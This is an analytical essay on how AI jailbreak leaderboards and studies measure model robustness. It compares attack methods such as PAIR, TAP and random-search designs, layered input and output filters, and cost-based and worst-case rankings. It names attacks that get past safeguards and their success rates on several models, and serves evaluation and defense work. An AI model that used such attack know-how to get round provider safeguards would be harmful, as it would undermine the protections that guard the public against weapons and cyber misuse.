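*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain. In the full report, $58 is the cost of finding a design that works in at least one domain, and most of the random designs that succeeded worked in only one. The expert designs produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Cyber was the cheapest domain, at $24.

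The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, including PAIR, TAP and GCG. Some of its attacks set the system prompt, plant a fake earlier exchange or add a scripted follow-up, so not all of them are single-turn. The lack of adaptive attacks helps explain why Fable 5 had a clean result on the leaderboard, while Franco's panel confirmed 620 harmful answers from the same model. Franco let an attacker model tailor its prompts to each request and covered many more subjects. On cybersecurity, the main subject the two studies share, TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of Franco's requests to Fable 5.

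### Is the test measuring a model or a product?

A commercial model rarely answers on its own. Its provider may run one filter on the incoming prompt and another on the answer, and some providers also monitor the model's reasoning or its internal activity. A jailbreak then has to get past every layer:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{prompt passes}) \times \Pr(\text{model complies} \mid \text{prompt passes}) \times \Pr(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{model complies})$$

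In a hypothetical example, half of an attack's prompts get through the input filter, the model complies with 40% of those, and the output filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. The attack succeeds 2% of the time, although the model complies fairly often with the prompts that reach it.

FAR.AI tested the models through each company's API, so the results also reflect any defenses the company had added. According to the leaderboard report, the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. The test can't show how GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 would behave without those layers. An open-weight model on an attacker's own computer has no such layers unless the attacker installs them. A comparison of gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.1 may therefore be between a model without added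 defenses and one that has them.

Adding a defense can also change which attack is strongest. In Shen and colleagues' tests, rewording each prompt before the model read it cut the success rate of RandomSearch, an attack that optimizes a prompt through random changes, from 35% to 5%. PAIR's rate fell only from 8% to 7%, leaving PAIR the more successful of the two. The self-reminder system message lowered PAIR's rate to 3% and RandomSearch's to 26%.

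System prompts also differ between products. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude or GPT writes its own, and a researcher using the API may send none. The same model can therefore have quite different attack success rates in two applications, as Llama-2 did against DRA under two system prompts.

Providers also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1, after the problem was addressed. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13. A test in early June might have found the jailbreak that prompted the restrictions, but its results would also have been labeled "Fable 5".

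### Which ranking suits which decision?

A developer can use an average over many attacks to check whether a new version has become weaker, provided the attacks stay the same. The average can also help a company choose a model for a public chatbot, where most users will try whatever prompts are circulating online. But the company should also look at the results for the subjects that matter to it. On Franco's figures, a security firm would prefer either Fable model to Opus 4.8, while a mental-health service would have good reason to avoid Fable 5.1.

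For deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon, the highest success rate of any attack is a better basis than the average, because a determined attacker will choose the best attack available. In Jailbreak Foundry, the highest rates were 82% for gpt-oss-120b and 94% for GPT-5.1, which are much closer together than the two models' averages. An attacker who tried all 30 attacks on every goal would succeed on at least that share of goals.

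A skilled enough attacker may break every model, in which case a worst-case ranking can separate models only by the effort required. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested, although finding them had become much harder.

A cost-based ranking measures the effort an attack takes, so it is the most useful of the three for a government or developer worried about attackers with limited time and money. The order of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker already has its toolkit but chooses designs at random. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one first, while a skilled attacker could need far fewer attempts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's designs were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.
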